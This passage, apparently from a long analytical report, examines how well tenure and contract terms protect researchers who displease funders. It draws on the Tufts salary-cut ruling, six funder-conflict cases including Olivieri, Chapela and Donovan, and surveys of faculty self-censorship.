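A tenure letter is unlikely to guarantee resources it does not mention, such as computing time or graduate students. A tenured researcher also may not have the right to act as principal investigator, the person who leads a grant-funded project. The university usually submits the grant application, so an administrator can stop the project by refusing to approve it, without affecting her post.

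### The ruling of 2026

The Tufts Daily reported in April 2026 that a state court had ordered Tufts to pay nearly $4 million in damages for breaching the tenure contracts. The salary cuts in the table total about $405,000 a year, so the award is close to ten years of lost salary, although damages in such a case can include more than lost pay.

The victory shows that a general promise of economic security can be worth real money. But a trial court's ruling does not bind courts in other states, and this one concerned promises Tufts made to people it tenured decades ago. A medical school that wants to avoid the same result can write a grant requirement into each new appointment, as Northwestern did in a more extreme form. TaxProf Blog's *This round to the profs, BUT??* welcomed the result but warned, citing the Boston Globe, that tenure remained at risk nationwide.

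The scientists also waited more than six years from filing the suit to the award. Meanwhile, Amy Yee, a cancer biologist, was earning about $60,000 and had taken on real estate work, according to *Tufts cut tenured faculty's pay. They're suing!*, a 2024 report in *Science*. A critic who can't live on reduced pay for several years may never benefit from a promise that a court would enforce.

### How a funder can hurt a tenured critic

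The Tufts scientists sued over contracts and wages, and they did not have to show that anyone disliked their research. But a funder could exploit a rule like this without speaking to the university.

Suppose a tenured professor earns $200,000 and a company's grant covers half of it. She publishes a study that embarrasses the company, which declines to renew the grant, and she can't find another. At the fastest rate that the 2017 plan allowed, her salary after the first round of cuts would be

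$200,000 × 0.9 × 0.75 = $135,000,

and after the second it would be

$200,000 × 0.9² × 0.5 = $81,000.

The company has made one decision, which it doesn't have to explain, and the university has applied a general rule. Nobody has accused her of anything, so she gets no hearing on whether her study was sound. In the earlier invented example, tenure prevented the harm of dismissal, but under a plan like Tufts's, losing the grant causes part of that harm anyway.

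The rule can also influence which funders a researcher approaches. Ana Soto, one of the eight, is known for research showing that bisphenol A, a chemical in some plastics, disrupts hormones. She told Science that some funders "won't pay a penny of my salary". Their grants can keep a laboratory running but don't help meet a salary target. In 2020 Soto chose to keep her laboratory staff rather than satisfy the rule, and covered 25 percent of her salary. The scientists' lawyer argued that pushing them away from such grants infringed their academic freedom, and The EDU Ledger reported their complaint that the rule penalized topics that attract less federal money. There is no sign that Tufts was targeting Soto's findings, but a researcher whose results threaten an industry could still suffer more than most because she has fewer sources of grants that would pay her salary.

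In a brief to the high court, the AAUP argued that financial pressure is one of the main ways powerful interests can make researchers conform, and that a secure salary is the safeguard. The Association of American Universities, which represents 69 research universities, replied in its own brief that a win for the professors would "create a financial crisis" at medical schools, which depend on grants. It added that people had understood for decades that these schools could cut the pay of unproductive tenured staff.

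Both arguments have some force. Tufts's medical school reported needing $20 million in one year to support its basic research. An opinion piece in CommonWealth Beacon took a middle position, accepting the loss of separate laboratories and modest pay cuts under carefully written policies. For a critic, the size of the possible pay cut probably matters more than whether any cut is possible, because a 10 percent cut would leave her uncomfortable but a 50 percent cut could force her out.

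A full university salary does not protect the research budget. Sharad Ramanathan, a Harvard biologist, lost grants worth about $1.5 million a year when the federal government froze Harvard's funding in a dispute with the university, according to Harvard Magazine's *Harvard Research Funding Cuts Are Illegal, Judge Rules*. The AAUP, which had sued alongside Harvard, won a ruling that the government had retaliated in violation of the First Amendment. That amendment restrains only governments, so a company or private foundation can usually decline to fund a researcher again because it disliked her last paper.

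### How common these salary rules are

The rules are common in American medical schools. Both sides in the Tufts case accepted that the "vast majority" of the country's medical schools tie basic scientists' pay at least partly to performance measures, including success in winning grants. That description covers both mild and severe schemes, so it does not show how many schools would halve a tenured professor's salary. The practice dates back to at least the 1990s, when tenured medical scientists sued the University of Southern California for $54 million (Finn, *Suit By 23 Tenured Faculty Members Against USC*). Their lawyer complained that the university had shortened their contract terms without reducing their duties.

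Some requirements go unenforced for years. Angry Bear's *Academic tenure* (2026) describes a medical school department that expected professors to raise half their pay from grants, though few of the tenured ones did. The writer, who spent 37 years on the faculty, never had a pay cut, but the school was about to introduce them. This is one person's recollection, but it points to a danger for critics. If most of a department misses its target, an administrator who wants to please a funder can enforce the target against one critic and truthfully say that she broke the rule. A researcher should therefore ask how many colleagues currently meet the requirement and what happened to those who did not.

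### Closures, findings of cause and legal costs

A tenure contract that omits the usual exception for a financial emergency may still not protect a researcher from dismissal in one, because a federal appeals court once held that a contract at Goucher College included the exception implicitly. Tufts's policy also allowed the university to end tenured posts when it discontinued a program, an exception that the 1940 Statement does not list separately.

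A center that depends on one donor is especially vulnerable because, if the donor leaves, the university can truthfully say that it has no money for the center, whatever the donor's reasons were. The researcher needs to know whether she holds tenure in the center or in the university as a whole, and whether the university must offer her another post before it lets her go. The university should also have to prove the financial emergency to someone other than its own trustees.

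A list of permitted causes for dismissal protects a researcher only as well as the process for deciding whether one of them applies. A current dispute at Harvard is partly about that process. Francesca Gino, a former tenured professor, sued the university after being accused of fabricating data. *Judge Sides With Harvard in Gino's Tenure Case* (Flaherty, 2026) reports that a federal judge ruled for Harvard in November. Gino has asked the judge to reconsider the contract claim. *Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino Asks Court to Reconsider Ruling* (Chavez and Devine Guzmán, 2026) reports her lawyers' argument that a court should examine an employer's finding of cause for itself unless the contract requires it to defer to the employer. Gino's case does not involve criticism of a funder, but a critic whom a funder accuses of misconduct would face the same question, and she would be much safer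 with a contract that lets an outsider re-examine the evidence.

Legal costs can silence a researcher who would eventually win in court. In the United States, each side usually pays its own lawyers, whoever wins, though some laws make exceptions.

If a funder sues the researcher, the important term is indemnity, a promise by the university to pay for her defense and any damages. She should check whether it covers interviews and public testimony as well as journal articles, and whether it continues after she leaves. She should also ask who controls the case, because a university that hopes for another gift from the funder might prefer to settle by having her withdraw the paper.

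### A checklist

Few researchers can negotiate all of the terms below. Those who need no laboratory should usually start with the salary.

| What to check | Strong guarantee | Weak guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Salary | A stated amount or formula, paid from the university's own budget | A title, or "economic security" with no figure |
| Share from grants | None, or a fixed limit on any pay cut | A target that administrators can raise |
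| Later policies | No reduction in pay or rights without the holder's consent | An appointment subject to whatever policies the university adopts |
| Space, computing and students | A written minimum that continues between grants | Resources only while a grant lasts |
| Leading projects | A right to apply for grants and lead the work | An administrator's approval each time |
| Dismissal for cause | Listed causes, a faculty hearing and independent review | A hearing board that only advises the president |
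| Closure or emergency | Tenure in the whole university, with a duty to offer another post | Tenure in a center that one donor supports |
| Grant agreement | No veto over publication and no early exit because of findings | A funder's right to stop paying at any time |
| Lawsuits by a funder | A written indemnity that covers papers and public statements | A decision by the university after the suit arrives |

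## Researchers who came into conflict with a funder, compared by job security

A funder can often hurt a critic without breaking any promise in the critic's contract. In each of the six disputes below, a researcher said or found something unwelcome to a company with financial ties to research at their institution. The disputes are ordered roughly by job security, from a job offer not yet taken up to full tenure.

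| Researcher | Post | What the funder or institution did | What the post protected | How long it took | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| David Healy, Toronto | A five-year job offer | Withdrew the offer after a critical lecture | Nothing in Toronto | About a year and a half | A settlement and a visiting post of one week a year |
| Joan Donovan, Harvard | Staff contract, without faculty status | Closed her project and ended her job | Very little | A year from the first notice to her exit | A tenure-track post elsewhere and an unresolved complaint |
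| Ignacio Chapela, Berkeley | Tenure track | Refused him tenure | His right to appeal | About a year and a half after the refusal | Tenure with back pay |
| Nancy Olivieri, Toronto | Clinical professor with a hospital post | The company stopped her trials and threatened to sue, and the hospital removed her as program director | Her professorship | More than seven years | Reinstatement and settlements |
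| Betty Dong, San Francisco | Faculty post in clinical pharmacy | The company blocked publication | Her job | About seven years | Publication |
| Tyrone Hayes, Berkeley | Tenured professor | The company tried to discredit him | His job and salary | More than a decade | He kept his post, but his laboratory ran short of money |

### David Healy's withdrawn offer

In May 2000, Toronto's Centre for Addiction and Mental Health offered David Healy, a psychiatrist at the University of Wales, a job running its mood disorders program, with a professorship at the University of Toronto, according to CMAJ. Later that year Healy gave a lecture at the centre criticizing the drug industry's role in university research. He also argued publicly that Prozac could lead some patients to suicide. The centre then withdrew the offer. The Canadian Association of University Teachers took up Healy's case. Its *Academic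 Freedom in Jeopardy at Toronto* quotes an email in which the centre's representative wrote that the lecture had "solidified" the view that Healy was not a good fit.

Prozac's manufacturer, Eli Lilly, had given more than $1.5 million to the centre's building campaign and had recently funded $1.3 million of research there. The centre's president, Paul Garfinkel, denied that the money had influenced the decision and told CMAJ that Healy had expressed "extreme views incompatible with scientific evidence". Even by the centre's own account, then, Healy lost the job because of his opinions. He had no post in Toronto from which to demand a hearing.

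David Healy sued the University of Toronto for $9.4 million and settled in April 2002. The university made him a visiting professor for one week a year, according to a press report reposted in *Healy vs. University of Toronto* (Fiddaman, 2011). The president of the Canadian Association of University Teachers called this a complete vindication (CAUT, *A Complete Vindication for David Healy*), which seems overstated because the original offer was for five years. Healy kept working in Wales throughout, so he was able to pursue the case.

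### Ignacio Chapela's tenure case

Ignacio Chapela was an assistant professor at Berkeley when he became a leading opponent of a 1998 agreement with the biotechnology company Novartis. Novartis paid $25 million over five years for privileged access to the university's plant research. Chapela's tenure review began in 2001. Inside Higher Ed reports that his department voted 32 to 1 in his favor and that his dean agreed. A panel of five also backed him unanimously, but a more senior faculty committee disagreed, and the chancellor refused him tenure in 2003.

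One member of that committee, the geneticist Jasper Rine, had helped to oversee the Novartis agreement and had financial dealings with biotechnology firms. Dalton (2004), in *Review of tenure refusal uncovers conflicts of interest*, reported that Chapela's dean and department chair asked four times for Rine's removal, without success. There was also a scientific reason to hesitate over Chapela, who had co-written a paper in *Nature* reporting that genetically engineered corn had contaminated native Mexican maize. The journal later stated that the evidence did not justify publication.

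A team from Michigan State University reviewed the Novartis agreement in 2004. According to a press report reposted in GMWatch's *Berkeley Novartis deal gets thumbs down from peer reviewers* (2004), the team found "little doubt" that the agreement had played a part in the tenure decision, but took no position on whether Chapela deserved tenure. It also concluded that the agreement had not compromised research at Berkeley (IPBiz, 2004). The finding about tenure is stronger evidence than Chapela's own complaint, but it doesn't show that he would have won tenure if he had kept quiet. Berkeley denied any wrongdoing.

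The university extended Chapela's appointment while he appealed, and 145 professors signed a petition for him. He sued in April 2005. Soon afterward a new chancellor, Robert Birgeneau, accepted a fresh committee's recommendation and gave him tenure with back pay to 2003, according to *Critic of campus' ties with biotech lost initial bid*, a press report on the website of Chapela's lawyers, Siegel & Yee. Birgeneau had been president of the University of Toronto when it dismissed the complaint about Healy as groundless.

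Because Chapela was on the tenure track, he had appeals that Healy never had, but one committee and a chancellor were also able to overrule nearly everyone who knew his work.

### Joan Donovan at Harvard

Joan Donovan's dispute with Harvard concerns money from the technology industry. The two sides disagree about most of the facts, but they agree that she was employed as staff, not faculty, although she taught a course. Donovan, a sociologist who studies online misinformation, joined Harvard's Kennedy School in December 2018 to run its Technology and Social Change project. In 2020 she also became research director of the school's Shorenstein Center. Her contract ran until December 31, 2024, according to *Disclosure of Evidence of Meta (formerly Facebook) influencing Harvard University's Kennedy School* (2023), the complaint that the legal nonprofit Whistleblower Aid filed for her. She says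 she raised about $12 million for the project.

In October 2021 Donovan obtained internal Facebook documents that a former employee, Frances Haugen, had leaked, and began planning a public archive of them. On October 29 she spoke about misinformation to the Dean's Council, a group of the school's major supporters. One member was Elliot Schrage, Facebook's former head of communications and policy. Donovan alleges that Schrage dominated the discussion, angrily told her she had misread the documents, and set off the events that led to her losing the job.

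Two people at the meeting told Semafor that Schrage had challenged Donovan aggressively (*Inside Harvard's misinformation meltdown*, 2023). A recording contradicts much of the rest. Stephanie Lee watched it for The Chronicle of Higher Education, and Hot Air's *Leading Misinformation Expert Accused of Misinformation* (2024), a hostile blog post, quotes her account at length. Schrage spoke for three minutes, said he disagreed with much of the analysis, and did not bring up the leaked files. Donovan then answered for five and a half minutes without interruption.

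In December 2021 the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, the philanthropy of Facebook's founder Mark Zuckerberg and his wife Priscilla Chan, pledged $500 million to Harvard for a center on artificial intelligence. The following August the Kennedy School's dean, Douglas Elmendorf, told Donovan that her project would have to close by June 2024. The complaint alleges that he also froze her hiring and fundraising, and later barred her from public events that might raise her profile. Semafor quotes a January 2023 email that supports part of this, in which Elmendorf mentioned "my earlier decision about not raising the profile of your projects". Harvard ended her employment on August 31, 2023, sixteen months before she says her contract was due to end.

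Donovan's complaint, which became public in December 2023, accuses the Kennedy School of destroying her project to protect donors connected to Meta, Facebook's parent company. It cites the timing of the pledge and Elmendorf's friendship with Sheryl Sandberg, Facebook's former chief operating officer, whom he had advised when she was a student. Semafor reports that Sandberg gave the school more than $5 million between 2012 and 2018. These facts give Elmendorf a possible motive but do not show that he acted on it.

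Harvard called the allegations false and said it had not fired Donovan, according to WBUR's *Joan Donovan files whistleblower complaint against Harvard* and GBH News. It said that every research project at the school needed a faculty leader, and that the school could not find a replacement after the project's original leader left. By its account, the school then gave the project more than a year to wind down, and most of the team stayed in other research roles. The Kennedy School also pointed out that it received none of the $500 million. A spokesman for the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative said it had "no involvement in Dr. Donovan's departure", according to CJR's *Joan Donovan speaks out about Meta and her ouster from Harvard* (2023).

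Harvard closed the project on which Donovan had been leading a team of more than 20 people, and eliminated her post as research director. It says that it did not fire her, presumably in part because it offered her a post as an adjunct lecturer. That distinction matters little in judging how secure such a job is.

The rule about faculty leaders allowed the dean to designate someone else to lead a project. Donovan says Harvard often made exceptions and nobody mentioned the rule when it hired her. A Harvard official told Semafor that the center's director, Nancy Gibbs, had formally sponsored the project since 2019 but had not led it intellectually. The school had apparently tolerated this arrangement for some years. A rule of this kind can serve as a pretext, as can the unenforced grant targets at some medical schools.

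The strongest evidence against Donovan's account is that Harvard published the Facebook archive without her. Latanya Sweeney, a Kennedy School professor, told The Harvard Crimson (2023) that she had been in charge of the archive from the start and that Meta had not influenced it. Meta asked for more than 800 redactions, and the school says its team made about 160, nearly all to protect the privacy of junior employees or outsiders. A school determined to please Meta would probably not have released the documents, although Donovan says the archive is less open and ambitious than the one she planned. Eleven former members of her project also told the Chronicle that they had seen no evidence of pressure from Meta, but Donovan stands by her account.

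Donovan's lack of protection is much easier to establish than Harvard's motive. She alleges that Elmendorf told her she had no academic freedom. Elmendorf told the Crimson that staff members' ideas were important, but that final decisions about projects, fundraising and publication "are elements of academic freedom that are left to the faculty members". Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor, objected that the university should extend academic freedom to a researcher as prominent as her. But by Elmendorf's account, someone in her post could raise millions of dollars for a project and have no say in whether it continued.

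Times Higher Education's *Harvard accused of pushing out scholar to please Facebook founder* (2023) reported that the state attorney general's office said it was reviewing the complaint, and that the US Department of Education would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Donovan also told CJR that she was filing a wrongful-termination action. No official finding on her allegations appears to be public. She moved to Boston University in September 2023 as a tenure-track assistant professor, but says Harvard kept the money she had raised. She said in Basken's *Interview with Joan Donovan* that she had savings and would always have options, and that she worried more about the junior researchers on her team.

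### Betty Dong and the clause in her contract

Betty Dong, a clinical pharmacist on the faculty of the University of California, San Francisco, agreed in 1987 to compare Synthroid, a leading thyroid drug, with cheaper versions. Synthroid's manufacturer, which became part of the drug company Boots, paid about $250,000 for the study. By 1990 Dong had found that the drugs were equivalent, which threatened the company's revenue because it charged more for its brand.

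Boots spent the next few years attacking the study. The medical journal JAMA accepted Dong's paper, but her contract forbade publication without the company's written consent. The university's lawyers would not promise to defend her, and in January 1995 she withdrew the paper shortly before it was due to appear. Meanwhile, a Boots employee published a reanalysis of her data that reached the opposite conclusion. JAMA printed her paper in April 1997, a year after the Wall Street Journal exposed the affair. Drummond Rennie, a deputy editor of the journal, told the story in an editorial in the same issue.

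Boots did not need to have Dong dismissed. A permanent post would have protected her salary, but she needed either a different study contract or an employer willing to pay for her legal defense.

### Nancy Olivieri and Apotex

The Canadian drug company Apotex had similar power over Nancy Olivieri, a professor of medicine at the University of Toronto who treated patients at the affiliated Hospital for Sick Children. In the 1990s she ran Apotex-sponsored trials of deferiprone, a drug that removes excess iron from the bodies of people who need regular blood transfusions. Her 1993 contract allowed the company to end the main trial at any time and to control the release of the data for a year afterward.

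Early in 1996 Olivieri found signs that the drug was losing its effect. The hospital's ethics board accepted that she had to tell her patients, but Apotex disputed the finding. On May 24 Apotex stopped both her trials and warned her of legal consequences if she told anyone about the risk. In February 1997 she identified a second possible risk, that the drug might worsen liver scarring. She informed patients and regulators despite further warnings.

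*The Olivieri Report*, which an independent committee completed for CAUT in 2001 after two years of work, concluded that Apotex should not have tried to silence Olivieri and that neither the university nor the hospital had supported her effectively. CAUT also campaigned for Olivieri, which is a reason for some suspicion, but the committee had hundreds of documents to work from. It rejected the finding of an earlier review, set up by the hospital, that she had failed to report the second risk to the ethics board. Her patients were no longer in a trial by then, so she had no such duty.

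The University of Toronto (1998) had defended its own conduct, saying that Olivieri had full academic freedom, that it had repeatedly offered to help her, and that her contract violated university policy. But the committee found that the policy at the time allowed sponsors to restrict publication for a year.

Olivieri kept her professorship throughout, but it gave her little protection inside the hospital. On January 6, 1999, the hospital removed her as director of its program for inherited blood disorders without letting her answer the charges. It also ordered her and three colleagues not to discuss their concerns in public. The hospital had no adequate grievance procedure for its medical staff. According to the committee, clinical professors at many Canadian universities had the same problem, because their rights as professors did not fully cover their hospital jobs.

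Olivieri got the program back in less than three weeks. Her lawyers, CAUT, the university's faculty association and scientists from abroad intervened, and the university's president then mediated an agreement. CAUT considered his intervention the key to the settlement, and credited itself and the faculty association with persuading him to act. Nearly three years after the first legal warning, the hospital also promised to support her financially if Apotex sued her. In return she moved her office to the hospital next door, according to The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Olivieri Medical Dispute Settled*.

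The university had a financial reason to avoid a fight with Apotex. The two had been discussing a donation since 1991, and in 1998 they agreed in principle on $20 million for the university and $10 million for its teaching hospitals. The donation would have been the largest in the university's history. In 1999 the university's president wrote to Canada's prime minister opposing drug-patent rules that would have hurt Apotex, and later apologized to the university for it.

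The donation explains the hospital's behavior less well. Its leaders declined a share of the gift, partly because of the controversy, and still treated Olivieri more harshly than the university did. They had been quarreling with her about money and the care of sickle cell patients since before Apotex stopped the trials. As in Scott Nearing's case at Pennsylvania, a critic's enemies may have several reasons for wanting her gone, and they can act on any of them more easily if her job is insecure.

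Apotex continued to fund the research of Gideon Koren, who had run the trials with Olivieri, and he published findings that the drug was safe and effective without disclosing that support. He also sent anonymous letters attacking Olivieri and her allies, and admitted it only after they obtained DNA evidence. In April 2000, two weeks after disciplining Koren, the hospital publicly referred allegations about Olivieri's care of patients to the medical regulator. The committee later found those allegations incorrect.

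CAUT's *Olivieri Wins Settlement* reports that Olivieri and her colleagues settled with the university and the hospital after a dispute of more than seven years. Her separate dispute with Apotex continued. In November 2008 an Ontario judge ordered the company to carry out a settlement that included $800,000 for her, but Apotex appealed, according to CAUT's *Apotex Inc. A Corporation Above the Courts*.

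### Tyrone Hayes and a tenured post

Tyrone Hayes, a biologist at Berkeley, had the most secure job of the six. In the late 1990s he studied the weedkiller atrazine with funding from its manufacturer, the agricultural business of Novartis, which soon became part of Syngenta. His conflict was with much the same company as Chapela's, at the same university. Hayes found that atrazine disrupted the sexual development of frogs. He stopped working for the company in 2000, repeated the research with other funding and published it in 2002.

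Rachel Aviv described Syngenta's response to Tyrone Hayes in The New Yorker in 2014, using internal documents that emerged from lawsuits over atrazine in drinking water. Syngenta's staff had discussed ways to discredit Hayes. While Duke University was considering hiring him, a Syngenta executive contacted a dean there about the company's relationship with him. Hayes stayed at Berkeley.

The science remained in dispute, and in 2007 the US Environmental Protection Agency concluded, relying heavily on Syngenta-funded research, that atrazine did not harm frogs' sexual development. Hayes also made himself an easy target by sending crude and taunting emails to Syngenta employees. The company complained to Berkeley about the emails in 2010, but he kept his post. A staff researcher on a contract like Donovan's might well have lost a job over them, so this is probably the clearest benefit of tenure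 in any of the six cases.

Tenure protected Hayes's laboratory less than it protected his job. By 2013 he was short of research money, and he accused Berkeley of charging him too much to keep his animals, which the university denied.

### What came from the post and what came from outside

Researchers with more secure jobs kept them more often. Hayes, Dong and Olivieri remained professors and Chapela received tenure, while Healy and Donovan lost the jobs in dispute. This is only weak evidence that tenure protects researchers, because the companies' known actions against Hayes, Dong and Olivieri were mostly aimed at something other than their university jobs. Boots blocked Dong's publication, Apotex withdrew a drug and threatened Olivieri with a lawsuit, and Syngenta attacked Hayes's reputation. The scientists in the Tufts case also kept their titles but lost pay and laboratory space.

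Most of the researchers who recovered needed help beyond what their own jobs provided. Canada's mutual defense organization for physicians paid Olivieri's lawyers for the first two years. Dong needed help from a newspaper and a journal editor. Chapela had a lawyer and an outside review, but won tenure only after Berkeley changed chancellors. Healy sued and got a settlement.

Job security may have mattered indirectly, by making it safer for other people to help. Four senior colleagues supported Olivieri at some risk to their own careers, and almost all of Chapela's department voted to give him tenure. More than 100 people at Harvard also backed Donovan by calling for the dean's resignation. But she had no tenure committee to appeal to, and the professor best placed to confirm her account publicly contradicted it.

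A steady income also helps a researcher sustain a long dispute. Each of these disputes lasted at least a year, and several lasted much longer. Healy had his salary in Wales, and Berkeley kept Chapela on while he appealed.

### Why famous cases cannot show how often tenure works

These six people are famous because something went badly wrong and they fought back in public. Inquiries and magazine profiles don't cover tenured professors who embarrass a donor without consequences, or researchers on yearly contracts who decide not to publish.

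This can hide even a large effect. As an example with invented figures, suppose 1,000 researchers with tenure and 1,000 without it each have a finding that would embarrass a funder.

| | With tenure | Without tenure |
|---|---|---|
| Have an embarrassing finding | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Publish it | 600 | 100 |
| Suffer retaliation after publishing | 30 (5%) | 30 (30%) |
| Reach the newspapers | 15 | 15 |

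In this example, researchers with tenure are six times as likely to publish as those without it, and those who publish are one-sixth as likely to suffer retaliation. Newspaper stories would still show 15 punished critics in each column, so someone who relied on them might decide that tenure makes no difference. If researchers without tenure also tend to leave quietly, so that only 3 of their 30 cases reach the newspapers, tenured critics would seem to suffer retaliation five times as often.

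The bias can also favor cases in which the researcher won. Journalists and unions may prefer stories with a sympathetic hero and a happy ending, and researchers who lose may sign agreements not to talk. Five of these six disputes took place at Toronto, Berkeley or Harvard, which attract far more press attention than most universities. The six also differ in many ways besides job security, including the country, the funder's power and the strength of the scientific evidence.

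A single case can still disprove a sweeping claim. Chapela's shows that a critic can win without having tenure at the start. To estimate how often a secure post protects researchers, a study would also have to count those who published without trouble and those who kept quiet.

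## Whether tenured academics speak more freely and keep their jobs

Surveys can include researchers who kept quiet, whom accounts of famous disputes leave out. Psychologists, free-speech campaigners and academic associations have asked thousands of American academics how freely they and their colleagues speak. They asked mostly about politics and upsetting colleagues, and hardly at all about funders, so at best the results show whether job security makes academics more outspoken in general.

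### What professors expect of one another

In *Is tenure justified*, Ceci, Williams and Mueller-Johnson (2007) presented dilemmas to 1,004 faculty members, randomly selected from top-ranked American institutions, and asked how colleagues would typically respond. In some dilemmas, a professor wanted to teach an unpopular course or do controversial research. In others, a professor had to decide whether to report a colleague who had misappropriated grant money or was having an inappropriate relationship with a student.

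The researchers compared three ranks, which helps to separate the effect of tenure from that of seniority. An American assistant professor usually doesn't have tenure yet, an associate professor usually does, and a full professor has tenure and no higher rank to reach. If protection from dismissal made people bolder, the biggest change should come between assistant and associate professor. Respondents instead expected it between associate and full professor. They thought full professors were more likely than anyone below them to teach the course, do the research and report the wrongdoing, and they expected tenured associate professors to behave more like untenured assistant professors than like full professors. Gender and type of institution made little difference to the answers.

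Two of the researchers explained the result in an essay for The Chronicle of Higher Education, which Soltan (2007) quotes at length in *Even With Tenure, Profs Pissing Their Pants*. An associate professor still needs colleagues' support to become a full professor, usually 12 to 20 years after the doctorate. Tenure removes the fear of dismissal but not the fear of a bad promotion vote. A critic of a funder could easily face the same problem, since the colleagues who vote on promotions may depend on that funder.

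Soltan, an academic blogger, preferred the simpler explanation that most professors are "born scared" and choose the job because it is safe. Hymie Rubenstein had made a similar complaint about tenure. Soltan's explanation would account for timidity at every rank, but it doesn't explain why promotion to full professor matters so much, unless bolder people are also more likely to be promoted.

Respondents also expected other people to act more boldly than they would themselves. They can't all have been right, because professors can't, on average, be more timid than their colleagues. Psychologists more often find the opposite error, in which people expect to behave better than others. If the respondents judged themselves accurately, they overestimated their colleagues, and academics of every rank speak up less than the survey suggests. The mistake could also do some harm, because a professor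 who assumes a colleague will report missing grant money has less reason to report it herself.

### What the critics said

The journal published the study with comments from other academics. Greenberg and Billings (2007), in *In defense of the tenure system*, accepted the findings but pointed out that survey answers do not always match experience. They had invoked tenure to defend colleagues, and few of those cases resembled the dilemmas in the survey. Jacobson (2007), in *Tenure and the political autonomy of faculty inquiry*, argued that the results can be interpreted in a way that undercuts the study's conclusion.

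In the harshest comment, *Scientific psychology and tenure*, the psychologist James Clark (2007) objected to how the researchers had analyzed and reported their results, and called the conclusion that the evidence does not support tenure "at best premature". He also complained that they had not translated their rating scale into terms that matter for policy. This omission matters to anyone deciding whether to create a secure post, because a higher average rating for full professors does not show how many more of them would publish an unwelcome study. It could be two in a hundred or twenty.

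Asking about typical colleagues can also hide an effect that tenure has on a minority. Suppose, with invented figures, that 3 in 100 untenured researchers and 9 in 100 tenured ones would publish a finding that embarrassed a major donor. Tenure would then triple the share of critics, but the typical researcher in both groups would still keep quiet, and a respondent who correctly predicted this would seem to be reporting that tenure has no effect. The Chronicle essay nearly conceded this when it allowed that tenure may protect "the few who most need it", who are the people an institution that wants a critic is trying to hire.

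In their reply, *Tenure and academic freedom* (2007), Ceci, Williams and Mueller-Johnson agreed that their findings needed confirmation but maintained that tenure, despite its important benefits, does not foster academic freedom. A survey of expectations cannot establish that tenure lacks this effect. Their narrower result, that academics did not expect tenure to change people much, is harder to dismiss because the respondents had watched many colleagues receive it.

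### What academics report about themselves

More recent surveys ask academics about their own behavior. The largest that separates tenured from untenured staff comes from the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a nonprofit that campaigns for free speech. FIRE emailed 112,510 academics at 55 American universities between March and May 2024, and 6,269 (5.57 percent) responded (Honeycutt, 2024, *Silence in the Classroom*).

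FIRE (2024) asked respondents how often they had felt unable to give an opinion on campus because they worried about how colleagues, students or administrators would react. About 27 percent said often, and another 37 percent said occasionally. The survey also asked how likely respondents were to censor themselves in settings such as lectures, emails and academic writing. It defined self-censorship as holding back views for fear of social, professional, legal or violent consequences, with examples ranging from exclusion from social events to assault.

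In every professional setting FIRE asked about, academics without tenure were more likely than tenured ones to say they would hold back, though FIRE acknowledged that the differences were small. Politics and the timing of the survey both seem to matter a good deal more than tenure.

| Groups compared | What they reported | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Without tenure and with it | Hiding their political views | 9 points |
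| Without tenure and with it | Being likely to self-censor in emails or class discussions | 5 points |
| Conservatives (55%) and liberals (17%) | Hiding political views at least occasionally to keep their jobs | 38 points |
| Faculty in 2024 (35%) and social scientists in the 1950s (9%) | Toning down their writing for fear of controversy | 26 points |

Tenure may work even though the gap between tenured and untenured staff is small, because FIRE's definition covers many fears that no employment contract could remove. To use invented figures, if 35 percent of academics in both groups held back for fear of their colleagues' disapproval, and another 5 percent of the untenured held back only for fear of losing their jobs, the survey would show a gap of 5 percentage points even though tenure had completely removed the fear it is meant to remove.

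Even so, some tenured academics don't feel safe. Honeycutt suggests that many of them doubt their universities would honor the terms of tenure if they offended the wrong people. This fits the overall results, in which about 28 percent of all respondents thought it unlikely that their administration would defend a speaker in a controversy over offensive speech, and only 27 percent thought academic freedom was secure on their campus. Some academics also fear their colleagues. A tenured full professor at the University of Texas at Austin told FIRE they felt pressure to conceal certain opinions, and described some academic units as "cult-like". A Cornell professor who had spoken up in a faculty meeting recalled a senior colleague's crude advice to shut up for the sake of the tenure vote.

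Tenured and untenured academics are hard to compare. If departments refuse tenure to people who speak too freely, the tenured group will contain more than its share of cautious people. A survey could then show almost no gap between the groups even if tenure made each person who received it somewhat bolder. Tenured academics are also older on average and may have less to lose for other reasons, which would make tenure's effect look larger than it is.

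The low response rate adds to the uncertainty. Almost 95 percent of the people FIRE contacted did not take part, and those with a grievance may have been more willing to answer. If this were equally true of both groups, it would inflate the totals without changing the gap between them. But even a modest difference between the groups could hide or create a gap of 5 points, for example if angry tenured professors responded more readily than angry untenured ones.

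FIRE's sample is less useful for research on funders because it left out medical, law and veterinary schools, except for some staff who also belonged to other departments. It therefore missed most medical scientists, including people in the position of Nancy Olivieri or the eight professors at Tufts, whose research or pay depended heavily on outside money. Among the academics it reached, 85 percent said their administration never pressured them to avoid controversial research topics. That is mildly reassuring about universities, but the question did not cover pressure from outside funders.

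The American Association of Colleges and Universities (AAC&U), the AAUP and the research organization NORC surveyed a broader group between December 2023 and February 2024: faculty of all ranks at two-year and four-year institutions. More than a third said their academic freedom had recently declined, and those who had become faculty members before 2018 were the most likely to say so (AAC&U, *Academic Freedom and Civil Discourse in Higher Education*, 2024).

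| Has less freedom than before to | Joined before 2018 | Joined later |
|---|---|---|
| Teach content without interference | 44% | 27% |
| Speak as a citizen | 44% | 23% |
| Speak in the running of the institution | 47% | 27% |

These figures are only a rough guide to the effect of tenure. Few people who joined after 2018 could have finished a tenure track by the winter of 2023, but the earlier group includes many staff who never had tenure. People with longer careers can also compare the present with more of the past, so they may notice a decline even if they are still freer than their junior colleagues. The table does show that senior academics feel affected too.

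A later analysis of the same survey, described by NORC (2025), grouped respondents to study how job security and influence shape their experience. This seems better than looking at tenure alone, since the study by Ceci and colleagues suggests that an associate professor may have job security but lack influence.

At Yale, the local AAUP chapter has since published a smaller survey about conditions after January 2025. Close to half of the 177 respondents were significantly concerned that the university would discipline them for their public engagement, according to the AAUP's *New Report Reveals Stark Concerns About Academic Freedom at Yale*. One in five said an administrator had asked them to change language about their courses, research or website. Worried professors were probably more likely than others to answer a survey from a professors' association, so the proportions may not hold for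 Yale as a whole.

### Why nobody can read a dismissal rate off a database

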